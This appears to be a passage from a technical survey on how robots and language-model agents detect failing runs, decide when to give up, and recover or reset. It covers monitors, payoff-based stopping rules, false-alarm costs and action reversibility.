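FLARE raised the π0.5 policy's average success rate across nine simulated tasks from 72.2% to 84.0%. Zhao and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately on four of these tasks.

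| Version | Average success on four tasks |
|---|---|
| π0.5 without FLARE | 60.5% |
| With retry training only | 70.0% |
| With retry training and reset skills | 73.5% |
| The same, with a person choosing the resets | 80.5% |

Most of FLARE's gain came from the retry training. The reset skills added only 7 successes in 200 runs, which could be due to chance. Having a person choose the resets added another 14, which suggests that better diagnosis could help more than the reset skills have so far.

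The resets can also fail. The robot reset the lid of a coffee machine in 84% of its attempts but a coffee pod, which it often had to pick up and stand upright, in only 24%. On a real robot, with 40 trials per task, FLARE raised the success rate from 62.5% to 75% for stacking three blocks and from 45% to 55% for inserting a U-shaped block.

*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) returns the robot to an earlier state without any further training. Before deployment, a vision-language model searches the demonstrations for safe intermediate states to use as checkpoints, such as the moment just after a successful grasp. While the robot works, the system compares the policy's internal representation of the scene with each checkpoint to track which one the robot passed most recently. Like STAC, its detector raises an alarm when successive plans are inconsistent. The arm then moves back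 to the most recent checkpoint, and the policy discards its old plan and starts again from there.

The researchers tested this on six tasks with a real two-armed robot, running each task 20 times. In a second set of runs, a person interfered, for example by moving objects or reopening drawers, until part of the task failed. The table also shows the results when they replaced either the detector or the choice of where to return.

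| Version | Success without interference | Success with interference |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Rewind-IL | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Another detector, same checkpoints | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| Same detector, backing up only until the alarm clears | 66.7% | 20.8% |

Backing up until the alarm cleared was almost useless, because it left the robot on the path that had led to the failure. Where the robot returned to therefore mattered more than which detector it used.

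Rewinding moves the arm but does not put objects back. If someone reopens a drawer, the scene resembles an earlier checkpoint, and the system can switch to that checkpoint and repeat the step. A scene with a cup on its side may not resemble any checkpoint, so the system would need something like FLARE's reset skills. Moving the arm directly back was safe only because nothing stood in the way. In a cluttered space, the robot would have to retrace its movements or plan a path.

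A general-purpose model can also control the robot directly and adjust the robot's movements to what it sees. Qin and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts at 42 simulated tasks without training on them, compared with 19.3% for the best specially trained policy. Such a model doesn't need stored checkpoints or reset skills, but it is slower and more expensive to run.

### When restoring the old state is a mistake

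An agent can restore the expected state and then finish its old plan, or it can make a new plan from the current state. The best new plan takes no more work to carry out, because restoring the state and finishing the old plan is one of the options the agent can consider when it replans. The advantage of restoring is that it takes less planning. Soutchanski notes that correcting a program is likely to take less computation than planning from scratch if much of the program remains. A learned policy may have to return to the expected state because it can't plan from an unfamiliar one.

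Fichtner and colleagues compare a robot that has taken a wrong turn into a dead end with one that has found a shortcut by accident. In a dead end, the only way out is back, so restoring and replanning lead to the same route. Suppose instead that the robot has found a shortcut. It is 20 meters from the point where it left its route and had 60 meters to go from there, but it is only 15 meters from its destination. Returning to the old route would mean driving 80 meters instead of 15.

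Restoration can make a robot undo a helpful change and then redo it. Suppose the "Rome" tower lacks only its R, and a colleague adds it. The Golog program's next step is to put an R on the O, but the O is no longer clear, so the simulation fails. The monitor finds that removing the R would let the program continue, so the robot takes the R off and then puts an R back. De Giacomo and colleagues admitted this weakness, which arises because their recovery procedure treats any exogenous event that disrupts the program as malicious.

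Testing the goal before looking for a correction would prevent this mistake. It would not help if the colleague had added the O while the R was still missing, because the robot would then remove the O and replace it. PLANEX avoids both mistakes because it can skip steps that someone else has already done.

Rewind-IL may have a similar weakness. Its alarm responds to a sudden change in the policy's plan, which a helpful event could also cause. If someone handed the robot the object it was about to pick up, the robot might return to an earlier checkpoint and start the pickup again. Zheng and colleagues suggest that future versions should check the scene before committing to a recovery.

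## How the task's payoff decides what to check and when to give up

Recovering from a discrepancy takes time and effort, so an agent also has to decide whether a task that is going badly is worth continuing. The decision depends on the payoff, which is what the agent gains or loses from each possible outcome.

Suppose an agent has two units of work left and one step until its deadline. Each step subtracts 1 point from its score and completes one unit with probability 0.5. If the deadline is hard, finishing on time earns 100 points and finishing late earns nothing. The agent can't complete two units in one step, so it should give up. If the reward instead falls by 10 points for each step of delay, the agent should continue. It needs four steps on average, so it would finish about three steps late and gain about 100 − 30 − 4 = 66 points.

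Stopping short of the goal can be best when overshooting is penalized. Suppose a robot is pouring a drink and the level is two centimeters below the line. The drink is worth 100 points at the line and 10 points less for each missing centimeter, but a spill scores −200. Another pour would raise the level by one, two or three centimeters with equal probability, scoring 90, 100 or −200 points. The average is about −3 points, so the robot should stop and keep the 80 points it has, even though another pour would probably improve the drink.

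Cohen and colleagues collected everyday examples of these payoffs. A video returned after closing time incurs a single late fee, a library book incurs a fine that grows daily, and cupcakes are bad if they come out of the oven too early or too late. Payoffs can also conflict. In one example, ice cream is best after ten minutes out of the freezer, but a hungry guest grows impatient during the wait. The combined penalty is lowest at about eight minutes, when the ice cream is still a little too hard.

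*CaRT* (2025) uses a declining payoff for language-model agents that gather information, for example by asking a patient questions before making a diagnosis. Each step multiplies the eventual reward by a factor γ of at most 1. With γ = 0.95, an agent with an 80% chance of a correct diagnosis should ask one more question only if the answer would raise that chance above 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 84%.

### Envelopes in the Phoenix planner

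The planner in Phoenix, the firefighting simulator, used a simple rule to predict whether a task would miss its deadline. It drew a boundary, called an envelope, on a graph of distance remaining against time. A vehicle that was too far from its destination at a given moment was outside the envelope, and the planner changed or replaced the plan without waiting for the deadline.

The envelope allowed some slack time at the start, when the vehicle didn't have to make any progress. After that, the boundary on the remaining distance fell in a straight line to zero at the deadline. For a trip of 10 km in 10 minutes with three minutes of slack, the boundary after six minutes is 10 × 4/7, or about 5.7 km. A vehicle with 7 km to go then would trigger replanning.

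More slack gives a slow vehicle time to catch up, but it also delays the warning when the vehicle is going to be late. In an example from *Early Warnings of Plan Failure, False Positives and Envelopes* (Cohen, St. Amant and Hart, 1992), a tight envelope detects a failing trip after six minutes but also raises an alarm about a vehicle that later speeds up and arrives on time. A looser envelope avoids the false alarm but detects the failing trip two minutes later.

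The researchers tested such rules on 1,139 simulated trips between points 70 km apart in Yellowstone National Park. With a deadline of 15,000 seconds, 654 vehicles arrived on time and 485 did not. A rule that predicted failure if at least 60 km remained after 5,000 seconds caught 54% of the late trips and raised a false alarm on 5.6% of the on-time trips. The best threshold depends on the value of an early warning compared with the harm of a false alarm.

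Cohen and colleagues then calculated the best threshold at each time for several payoffs. The thresholds lay roughly along straight lines, so a straight envelope with the right slack could come close to the best performance. Until then, the designers had set the slack by trial and error.

### The best rule for a hard deadline

Hansen and Cohen, in *Learning a Decision Rule for Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines*, derived the best boundary from the payoff. Their agent knows the number of steps left before the deadline, t, and the number of units of work left, d. At each step, it either gives up, which is worth 0, or continues for one more step. Continuing costs a fixed amount and completes one unit with probability p. If E is the cost of a step, written as a negative number, the value of being in a state is

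V(t, d) = the larger of 0 and p × V(t − 1, d − 1) + (1 − p) × V(t − 1, d) + E.

If no work is left, the value is the full reward. If time has run out and work remains, the value is 0. Dynamic programming works backwards from these end points.

In their example, p = 0.5, the reward is 100 and E = −1. With one step and one unit left, the agent has an even chance of earning the reward, so V(1, 1) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 49. With one step and two units left, the agent can't finish and continuing would only lose a point, so V(1, 2) = 0. These two results give V(2, 2) = 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 23.5, and V(2, 1) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 49 − 1 = 73.5. The table continues the calculation, and a zero means the agent should give up.

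| Reward of 100 | 1 step left | 2 steps left | 3 steps left | 4 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of work left | 49 | 73.5 | 85.8 | 91.9 |
| 2 units | 0 | 23.5 | 47.5 | 65.6 |
| 3 units | 0 | 0 | 10.8 | 28.1 |
| 4 units | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 |

With this reward, the agent continues in every state in the table from which it could still finish on time. Reducing the reward to 10 moves the boundary between continuing and giving up.

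| Reward of 10 | 1 step left | 2 steps left | 3 steps left | 4 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of work left | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 2 units | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 3 units | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 units | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent now gives up with three units and three steps left, because a one-in-eight chance of 10 points is worth less than the expected loss of points from taking the steps.

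The reward also limits how large a task is worth starting. Each unit takes two steps on average, so the agent loses an average of 2 points per unit. Fifty units would cancel the reward of 100 points, so the agent should not start a task of that size or larger, however distant the deadline. With a reward of 10, it should not start a task of five units or more.

An agent should sometimes give up on a task it will probably finish, or continue with one it will probably fail. With ten steps until the deadline and five units of work left, it has a 62% chance of finishing on time, but it should give up if the reward is only 10. If the reward is 100, it should continue even with eight units left, when its chance of finishing is only 5.5%. Continuing makes sense because the agent commits to only one more step. If that step fails, it gives up and has lost 1 point. If it had to keep working until the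 deadline, it would lose about 4.5 points on average. A monitor that reports only whether a task will probably fail therefore doesn't give the agent enough information to decide.

The calculated boundary had much the same shape as the envelopes the Phoenix designers had drawn by hand. The calculation assumes that checking progress uses no time or other resources. When checks do use resources, the agent should check more often as it gets closer to the boundary, whereas Phoenix checked every 15 simulated minutes.

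The same method can include ways of recovering. The agent treats each one as a separate task with its own point deduction and chance of success, and chooses the option with the highest expected value. With three units and two steps left, for example, continuing has no chance of success. If asking a colleague for help would deduct 40 points but give a 90% chance of finishing on time, it would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 40 = 50 points.

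### Learning the boundary from experience

An agent that doesn't know its chance of progress can learn the value of each state by temporal-difference learning. It starts with a guess for each state. After each step, it adds the step's negative reward to its guess for the new state, then moves its guess for the previous state a tenth of the way toward that sum.

Suppose the agent's guess for V(2, 1) is 60, and it already has the correct value of 49 for V(1, 1). If the next step completes the work, the result is 100 − 1 = 99, and the guess rises to 63.9. If the step achieves nothing, the result is 49 − 1 = 48, and the guess falls to 58.8. Both outcomes are equally likely, so over many attempts the guess settles around 73.5, which is the average of 99 and 48 and the value in the table.

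In Hansen and Cohen's simulation, the agent practiced on thousands of tasks and learned values almost identical to the exact ones. It learned many times faster when it used a formula with three adjustable weights instead of a table, because each experience also improved the estimates for similar states.

However, the agent learns about a state only if it continues from there. An agent whose boundary is too generous continues with some hopeless tasks, loses points and corrects its estimates. But if bad luck makes the boundary too cautious, the agent always gives up in the affected states and never discovers that it could have succeeded. Hansen and Cohen therefore added a random number between −1 and 1 to the estimated value before each decision, so that the agent would sometimes continue when it would otherwise have given up. Noise of this size can correct only small errors, because an agent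 that estimates a state's value at −5 would still always give up there.

### Deciding when a coding agent should stop

*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor to stop coding agents that were likely to fail. The monitor is a group of small language models that read an agent's three most recent actions and their results. They check the agent at its fifth step and every third step after that, and stop it if their average failure score crosses a threshold. The training runs had all continued to the end, so they included successes that an overcautious monitor would have cut short. If an operator retrained the monitor only on runs it had let finish, the learning problem that Hansen and Cohen described would return.

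A monitor lowers the cost per solved problem only if the share of the agent's costs it saves is greater than its own cost, as a share of the same total, plus the share of successful runs it stops by mistake. In a test on 425 software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, the agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, solved 306 problems for $28.44 without a monitor. The StopLoss monitor cost $0.44, preserved 99% of the successes and reduced the cost per solved problem by 4.5%. When the larger model GPT-5.6 Sol served as the monitor, its checks cost $33.20, more than the work it was supervising.

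A lower cost per solution is not necessarily better for the user. These figures imply that StopLoss saved about $1.55 in total and lost three solutions. For someone with only these 425 problems, StopLoss was worthwhile only if each solution was worth less than about 52 cents. But for someone with a fixed budget and a long list of similar problems, the $1.55 would pay for about 17 more solutions. On a second set of problems, from SWE-bench Pro, StopLoss reduced the cost per solution by 24% but stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded, which a user who valued solutions highly would not accept.

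*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose what share of successful runs the monitor must preserve. Someone who values each solution highly can set a high target and accept smaller savings in computation. The method makes several checks early in a run and divides the permitted loss of successful runs among them. With a target of 90%, it saved 1.5 to 8.8 times more computation than the best single check.

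An agent can also judge for itself whether to give up, but it needs a good estimate of the work that remains. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded runs to five language models that are no longer the newest. At each turn, it asked the model how much more of the budget the run would need, or whether success had become impossible. The budget was usually a number of tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the model underestimated the remaining need more often than it overestimated. On runs that would fail, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used.

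Underestimating the remaining work leads an agent to continue when it should give up. In Hansen and Cohen's example, an agent with ten steps and nine units of work left should stop. If it believed only five units were left, it would value the task at 54 points and continue. The models' warnings came late, but Lin and colleagues found that stopping at the first prediction of "impossible" would still have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

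### Choosing which preconditions to check

The payoff also affects which facts an agent should check before it needs them. If an agent monitored every precondition of its remaining steps, most of the reports would make no difference. For example, a traffic jam on a road it won't reach for hours may clear by then. But if the agent doesn't check until it is in the jam, it may have only poor options left.

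In *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, Boutilier calculated the value of a report from the difference it could make to the plan. Suppose a robot plans to drive from A through B to C, and the road from B to C may be closed. The value of an accurate report just before it leaves B is

the probability that the road is closed × (the value of the best alternative from B − the value of driving into the closure and recovering).

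In this invented example, completing the plan is worth 20 points. The best alternative is worth 15 points if the robot learns of the closure at A and 12 if it learns at B. If the robot drives into the closure, it gets 6 points. The road is already closed in 4% of cases when the robot is at A, and in another 6% it closes before the robot leaves B. A report at B is therefore worth 0.10 × (12 − 6) = 0.6 points. If each report subtracts 0.5 points from the payoff, the robot's choices compare as follows.

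| When the robot checks the road | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never | 18.60 |
| At A only | 18.46 |
| At B only | 18.70 |
| At both A and B | 18.34 |

The best choice is to check only at B. A check at A allows a better detour, but it misses most closures because they haven't happened yet. The robot also can't value the two checks separately, since the benefit of checking at A depends on whether it will check again at B.

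An unreliable report may be worth nothing. Suppose the report at B is "closed" for every closed road but also for 30% of open roads. The probability that the road is really closed after a report of "closed" is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.27), or about 27%. Driving on would still earn about 16 points on average, more than the 12 from the alternative. The robot would drive on after either report, so it should not give up anything to get the report.

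For a longer plan, Boutilier described the whole problem as a POMDP. Before each step, the agent decides what to check and then whether to continue.

| Part of the POMDP | In precondition monitoring |
|---|---|
| States | Every combination of preconditions that hold or have failed |
| Actions | Check any of the remaining preconditions, then continue the plan or switch to the best alternative |
| Transition probabilities | The chance that a precondition fails during a step, or that a failed one becomes true again |
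| Observations | Reports that a precondition holds or has failed, with known error rates |
| Rewards | The value of the completed plan, of each alternative and of recovering from a failed step, minus the cost of the reports |

Exact solutions quickly become impractical. One three-step plan took 2.7 hours to solve, and Boutilier stopped the calculation for another after 21 hours.

His approximation solves a separate two-state problem for each precondition, as if no other precondition could fail. During execution, the agent checks a precondition whenever the solution to its problem calls for a check, and abandons the plan if any of the solutions calls for abandoning it.

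This simple combination can be too optimistic when several preconditions are uncertain. If the robot's route had five roads, each open with probability 0.9, no single road would justify abandoning the plan. Considering one road at a time, continuing would be worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 6 = 18.6 points, compared with 15 for the alternative at A. But all five roads are open only 59% of the time, so the plan would be worth about 14.3 points if the robot couldn't check them on the way. A refined version reduces this error by working backwards from the last step. At each step, it replaces the value of complete success with an estimate that accounts for the possible failure of later preconditions.

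Boutilier could compare these methods with the exact solution for only one plan, the three-step plan that had taken 2.7 hours to solve. The approximation took about six seconds. Across 1,331 combinations of initial probabilities, the simple version lost an average of 4.9% of the best possible value and at most 16.6%, while the refined version lost an average of 4.7% and at most 14.2%. When every precondition was at least 90% likely to hold, the simple version always made the best decision. On a five-step plan, the refined version did up to 28.5% better than the simple one. A 400-step plan took about four hours on a computer from around 2000, so the method can handle long plans, but this result doesn't show how good its decisions are on them.

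The method also assumes that preconditions fail independently, whereas a storm may close several roads at once. Boutilier suggested reducing the work by concentrating on critical points, after which abandoning the plan loses much more value. In the route example, the alternative's value drops by only 3 points between A and B but by another 6 once the robot drives into the closed road, so the most important time to check is just before it leaves B.

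## When acting on an alarm is worth its cost

An alarm is useful only if the agent has a response that improves the outcome. A robot whose bowl is slipping may be able to tighten its grip, but an alarm after the bowl has hit the floor is too late. A false alarm can do harm, because a robot that puts down a bowl it was holding securely and starts again may fail on the new attempt. Several methods, including *Learn then Bet* (2026), limit how often a monitor interrupts successful runs. The paper acknowledges that the effect of an interruption depends on the application.

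### Recoverability and its horizon

A state is recoverable if at least one available response still has a stated minimum probability of success. Suppose the minimum is 50%, and a robot has dropped a block behind a shelf and has a 5% chance of retrieving it. The state is not recoverable if the robot has no other response. If it can also ask a person to hand it the block, and this works 90% of the time, the same state is recoverable. Recoverability depends on the state, the available responses and the time remaining.

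The recoverability horizon is the last checkpoint in a run at which the state is recoverable. After the horizon, an alarm is unlikely to rescue the run, but it can still save time by ending a run that will probably fail.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) located these horizons by restarting simulated robots from saved states. The researchers recorded 1,562 runs of two robot policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, and 262 runs failed. They then made 128,340 restarts, most with small random changes to the arm's movements. After a restart, the robot either continued as before or carried out a scripted recovery, in which it paused, lowered and released anything in its gripper, drew back its arm and returned control to the policy. The researchers called a state recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success within the run's original limit of 220 steps was at least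 50%.

The table shows how many failed runs contained at least one recoverable state.

| Policy and condition | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, movement noise of 0.2 | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, movement noise of 0.3 | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, 34 of the 66 failures had a recoverable state if the robot could choose between continuing and running the script. The script moved the typical horizon from step 44 to step 64. Continuing worked in some of these runs only because the random changes gave the robot another chance. When the researchers removed those changes, continuing never succeeded, while the script still offered a way to recover in 31 of the 61 failures they could replay exactly.

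With π0.5, the script helped no more often than continuing, and the typical horizon came earlier, at step 70 instead of step 90. In the last two rows, where the researchers had deliberately weakened the policy with noise, the script made recovery less likely. One probable reason is that many of these failures were bad luck, so the policy could succeed by trying again. The script used 20 to 30 of the remaining steps and made the robot let go of objects it may have been holding correctly.

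A run can also become recoverable again. In 8 of 20 failures retested with more restarts, the script's chance of success did not simply decline over time. For example, a hypothetical robot carrying a cup across a gap between two tables can safely release the cup before or after the gap, but not above it.

### Alarms that come too late

In some tasks, researchers can locate the horizon almost exactly. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) studied a robot arm that carries a box on a flat tray at maximum speed. The box slides off if the tray changes direction too sharply. To find the last moment at which an emergency stop would keep the box on the tray, they repeated the same movement and stopped the arm at different times. They first stopped it halfway to the moment of the fall, then tried a later stop if the box stayed on or an earlier one if it fell, halving the interval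 each time. They did this in simulation and on a real robot.

This search assumes that once stopping no longer helps, it never helps again. That is plausible for a sliding box, but the cup and gap examples show that it isn't true for every task and response.

Shangguan and colleagues counted an alarm after the last useful moment as a false positive, even if the box fell. They trained a detector to track the box's motion relative to the tray. On the real robot, it caught 98.5% of failures, and 94.4% of its alarms were correct and in time. The alarms came about 93% of the way to the last useful moment, so the robot completed most of the movement that was still safe.

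The robot can also respond by slowing down as the risk rises. In one run, it would have dropped the box 0.86 seconds into a movement planned to last 1.2 seconds, but it slowed down and finished in 1.3 seconds. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds. A false alarm here would only delay the robot slightly.

Other responses take time to prepare. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor on a simulated kitchen robot that plans 50 actions at a time. The monitor compares the camera's view with the expected effects of those actions. After an alarm, the policy takes about 0.3 seconds to rewrite the rest of the plan, and the robot keeps carrying out the old plan in the meantime. *CheckVLA* defines the irreversibility time as the point after which none of the tested repairs can restore success. An alarm is timely only if the new actions can begin before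 that point. The monitor gave timely alarms for 77.9% of the failures caused by disturbances such as a push to the robot's base, and false alarms on 4.8% of successful runs.

Delay can cancel the benefit of an alarm. The robot succeeded in 55.8% of the disturbed runs with no delay, 47.6% with a delay of 0.3 seconds, and 31.4% with a delay of one second. A robot that ignored the alarm and waited for its next scheduled plan succeeded in 34.0%, so with a one-second delay it was better not to react.

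The monitor gave timely alarms for 82% of failures from heavy disturbances and 71% of those from light ones, but only 42% of the heavy cases were recoverable, compared with 90% of the light ones.

Some errors can't be repaired once the agent has acted. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) examined 30 runs in which language-model agents had made errors while using software tools. In nine of them, the researchers could identify exactly when repair became impossible, and each time it was at the erroneous action. An alarm after the action could not have helped in those runs, so the agent would have had to check before acting. In 14 other runs, the error was still repairable at the end of the run.

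A late alarm doesn't necessarily mean the detector is poor. In the *RESCUE* experiments, every monitor usually raised its alarm after the horizon, the last state from which continuing could succeed. But the horizon typically fell in the first third of the run, so an alarm at a random time would also have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

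Even when an agent can't rescue a failing run, it can save time by stopping and starting again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derived how many false alarms these savings can justify for a robot that stops at every alarm, resets the scene and tries again. The table defines the quantities and gives invented example values. Costs are in units of one reset, and each step in the example costs a thousandth as much as a reset.

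| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of runs that fail without a monitor | 0.1 |
| d | Share of failing runs that the monitor catches | 0.8 |
| c | Cost of one step | 0.001 |
| T | Step at which a failing run would end | 220 |
| t | Step at which the monitor catches it | 120 |
| u | Step at which a false alarm occurs | 60 |
| S | Step at which the interrupted run would have succeeded | 100 |
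| R | Cost of a reset | 1 |
| C | Expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start without a monitor | 0.236 |

The last value follows from the others if successful runs average 100 steps. Every attempt either succeeds or leads to a reset and another attempt, so C = p(cT + R + C) + (1 − p)cS. Solving for C gives 0.1 × 1.22 ÷ 0.9 + 0.1, or about 0.236.

A failing run needs a reset and a new attempt whether or not the monitor stops it. A correct alarm therefore saves only the remaining steps, worth c(T − t). Averaged over all runs, the saving is

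p × d × c(T − t).

A false alarm makes the robot pay for a reset and a new attempt that it didn't need, although it avoids the remaining steps of the interrupted run. If f is the false-alarm rate, the average loss over all runs is

(1 − p) × f × [R + C − c(S − u)].

Setting the loss equal to the saving gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

f* = p ÷ (1 − p) × d × c(T − t) ÷ [R + C − c(S − u)].

In the example, 100 of every 1,000 runs fail, and the monitor catches 80 of them. Each catch saves 100 steps, or 0.1 resets, for a total of 8 resets. Each false alarm wastes 1 + 0.236 − 0.04, or about 1.196 resets. The savings therefore offset 6.7 false alarms among the 900 successful runs, a rate of about 0.7%. Above that rate, the robot would do better without the monitor.

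An ideal detector, one that catches every failure at step 0, would save 22 resets in this example. Acting on its alarms would be worthwhile only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.0%. Using their own data, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated limits on the false-alarm rate of 2.0% to 2.4% for π0.5 and 2.8% to 3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT.

These limits are below the 5% that designers often choose when calibrating a detector. Guaranteeing a rate of 0.7% with conformal prediction requires at least 142 successful runs for calibration, compared with 19 for 5%.

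### How real monitors compared

One of the simpler monitors tested on the altered tasks raised an alarm if the robot's hand had hardly moved for some time. With OpenVLA-OFT it caught 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133, so its break-even rate was 1.0%. Its threshold was set to give false alarms on 5% of successful runs, but on new runs the rate was 7.25%. Acting on these alarms raised the cost of each completed task by 0.08 resets, or about 28%.

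A learned detector modeled on the one in *SAFE* ranked failures well, but on new tasks its false-alarm rate rose from the intended 5% to 26.5%. The detector added about 0.5 resets per completed task, whereas a rule that used no sensors and stopped any run still going at step 168 had almost the same cost as never stopping.

The researchers then chose thresholds to minimize cost instead of aiming for 5% false alarms. In five of eight cases, the monitor never raised an alarm on new runs. Replacing the reset with the scripted recovery cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but on the altered tasks no monitor was clearly better than having none.

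The monitors did much better on standard measures of accuracy and timing, passing 61 of 75 comparisons, but they clearly lowered the cost in none of 15 comparisons. Part of the reason they scored well on accuracy is that every failed run lasted until the 220-step limit, so a score that only counted steps could separate failures from successes perfectly while giving no early warning. The simple movement monitor's AUROC fell from 97.9 to 63.7 when measured on only the early part of each run.

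### When the verdict changes

The break-even rate is low in these examples because failures are fairly rare, a reset takes a long time, and a failure wastes only time. Changing one of these conditions in the worked example can make the rate several times higher.

| Change to the example | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| Half of all runs fail | 3.5% |
| A reset costs as much as 50 steps instead of 1,000 | 6.3% |
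| A failure also causes damage worth 5 resets, which stopping prevents | 26% |

When failures are common, the monitor has more chances to save time and fewer successful runs to interrupt. In the experiments, the learned detector lowered the cost in three of six tests on the weakened policies. The largest reduction was 0.04 resets per completed task, in a condition where 34% of runs failed.

The conclusion changes only if a reset counts for quite little. The movement monitor still increased the cost when a reset counted for only two successful runs, compared with half a successful run in the table.

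The last row matters most for real robots. The cost model in *RESCUE* counts only time and resets, and failures in simulation cause no damage. If a robot is about to drop a glass or injure someone, stopping it unnecessarily in a quarter of successful runs may be reasonable. The study's results therefore don't show that monitors are useless when failures can cause damage or injury. They also exclude the cost of running the monitor, which can exceed the savings, as Liang and colleagues found when large models supervised coding agents.

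Stopping a software agent doesn't require anyone to put objects back, so its designer can accept many more false alarms. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that is allowed to stop up to 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. At that setting, it catches 72.2% of failing runs and saves half the tokens, which the system can use for new attempts.

But other ways of saving computation can work better than stopping runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tested a method that chose which tasks to attempt next, based on their chances of success, within a fixed token budget. A method that only stopped failing runs solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks, depending on the budget. Adding the monitor to the task-choosing method brought no improvement.

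### Interventions that disrupt successful runs

A reset discards a run completely. A milder intervention, such as a warning or an undone step, lets the agent continue but may still throw it off course. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured both effects by running language-model agents on the same tasks with and without a monitor. Let p be the share of runs that fail without interventions, r the share of those failures that the interventions rescue, and h the share of would-be successes that they ruin. The success rate rises if pr is greater than (1 − p)h, which means that

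p > h ÷ (r + h).

In a trial of 50 simulated household tasks, interventions rescued about 12% of failures and ruined about 56% of successes. They could therefore help only if more than 82% of runs would otherwise fail. The failure rate was 89%, so interventions should have produced a small gain. On the full set of 202 tasks, the success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6% with the more effective kind of warning.

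On a question-answering benchmark, where the agents usually succeeded, the same monitor did not help and sometimes did serious harm. Although it had an AUROC of 94 on held-out runs, undoing the actions it flagged as likely to lead to failure cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38%. Another agent, GLM-4.7, was almost unaffected.

Poor timing of the alarms explains only part of the harm. A third agent, Qwen-3-8B, answered 57% of the questions correctly without interruptions, 51% with the monitor, and 49% with the same number of interruptions at random moments. The interventions that ruined otherwise successful runs on this benchmark all came within the first two steps, when the agent was about to answer correctly. After its first action was undone, the agent often abandoned that answer and began an unnecessary search.

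The same formula can compare repairs for robots, if p is the share of runs triggering an alarm that would otherwise fail. The best rewriting rule in *CheckVLA* rescued 16.9% of failing runs and ruined 2.8% of successful ones, so it helps if p is above 14%. A cruder rule, which planned new actions without accounting for those the robot would carry out in the meantime, rescued 10.1% and ruined 8.9%, which raises the threshold to 47%. A better repair can therefore make a monitor worthwhile even if its detector doesn't improve.

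Even if a monitor could predict failures perfectly, it would still need a good way to respond to them. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that intervening only in runs that were going to fail would raise success on the question-answering benchmark by 4 to 8 percentage points. Letting the agent finish two separate attempts and always choosing the better one would add 7 to 11 points. This uses more computation and requires a reliable way to choose, but it doesn't disturb an attempt in progress.

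A monitor can also learn to predict the value of a response instead of the probability of failure. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed language-model agents to the same point in a task and tried continuing, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. Among the states with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. The expert could still complete the task in the first group, but it was too late in the second. A more accurate estimate of failure risk would not separate the two groups, because the agent really was likely to fail in both.

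A model of the same type, given the same inputs but trained to predict how much an expert would achieve from each state, reduced the average loss from choosing the wrong option by about four-fifths. In a test on 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the expert, a controller trained on the results of all three options handed over 35% of the tasks, and 45% succeeded. A controller that responded to failure risk handed over 48%, but only 37% succeeded. The advantage was small on two reasoning benchmarks, where the only help available was having the same model check its work and answer again.

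## Checking before fatal and irreversible actions

For some actions, the recoverability horizon comes before the action. If a robot has to cut its only board to length, it has to check before it cuts, because measuring the board afterward may reveal a mistake but can't correct it.

### Four classes of action

The table sorts actions by what it takes to undo them.

| Class | Robot | Software agent |
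|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Move a box to another table | Add an item to a shopping cart |
| Costly to reverse | Tip a tray of sorted screws onto the floor | Order an item that may have to go back to the seller |
| Irreversible | Cut a board | Send an email |
| Fatal | Go down a staircase where a fall would wreck the robot | Erase a disk that may hold the only copy of the files the task needs |

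Irreversible actions are often harmless or necessary, whereas a fatal one can end the task or the agent.

Planning researchers have formally defined reversibility. In *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021), an action is uniformly reversible if one fixed sequence of further actions undoes it from every state in which the agent could have taken it. This definition doesn't account for the cost of that sequence. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) added a budget, so an action is reversible only if the agent can return to its earlier state within a stated cost.

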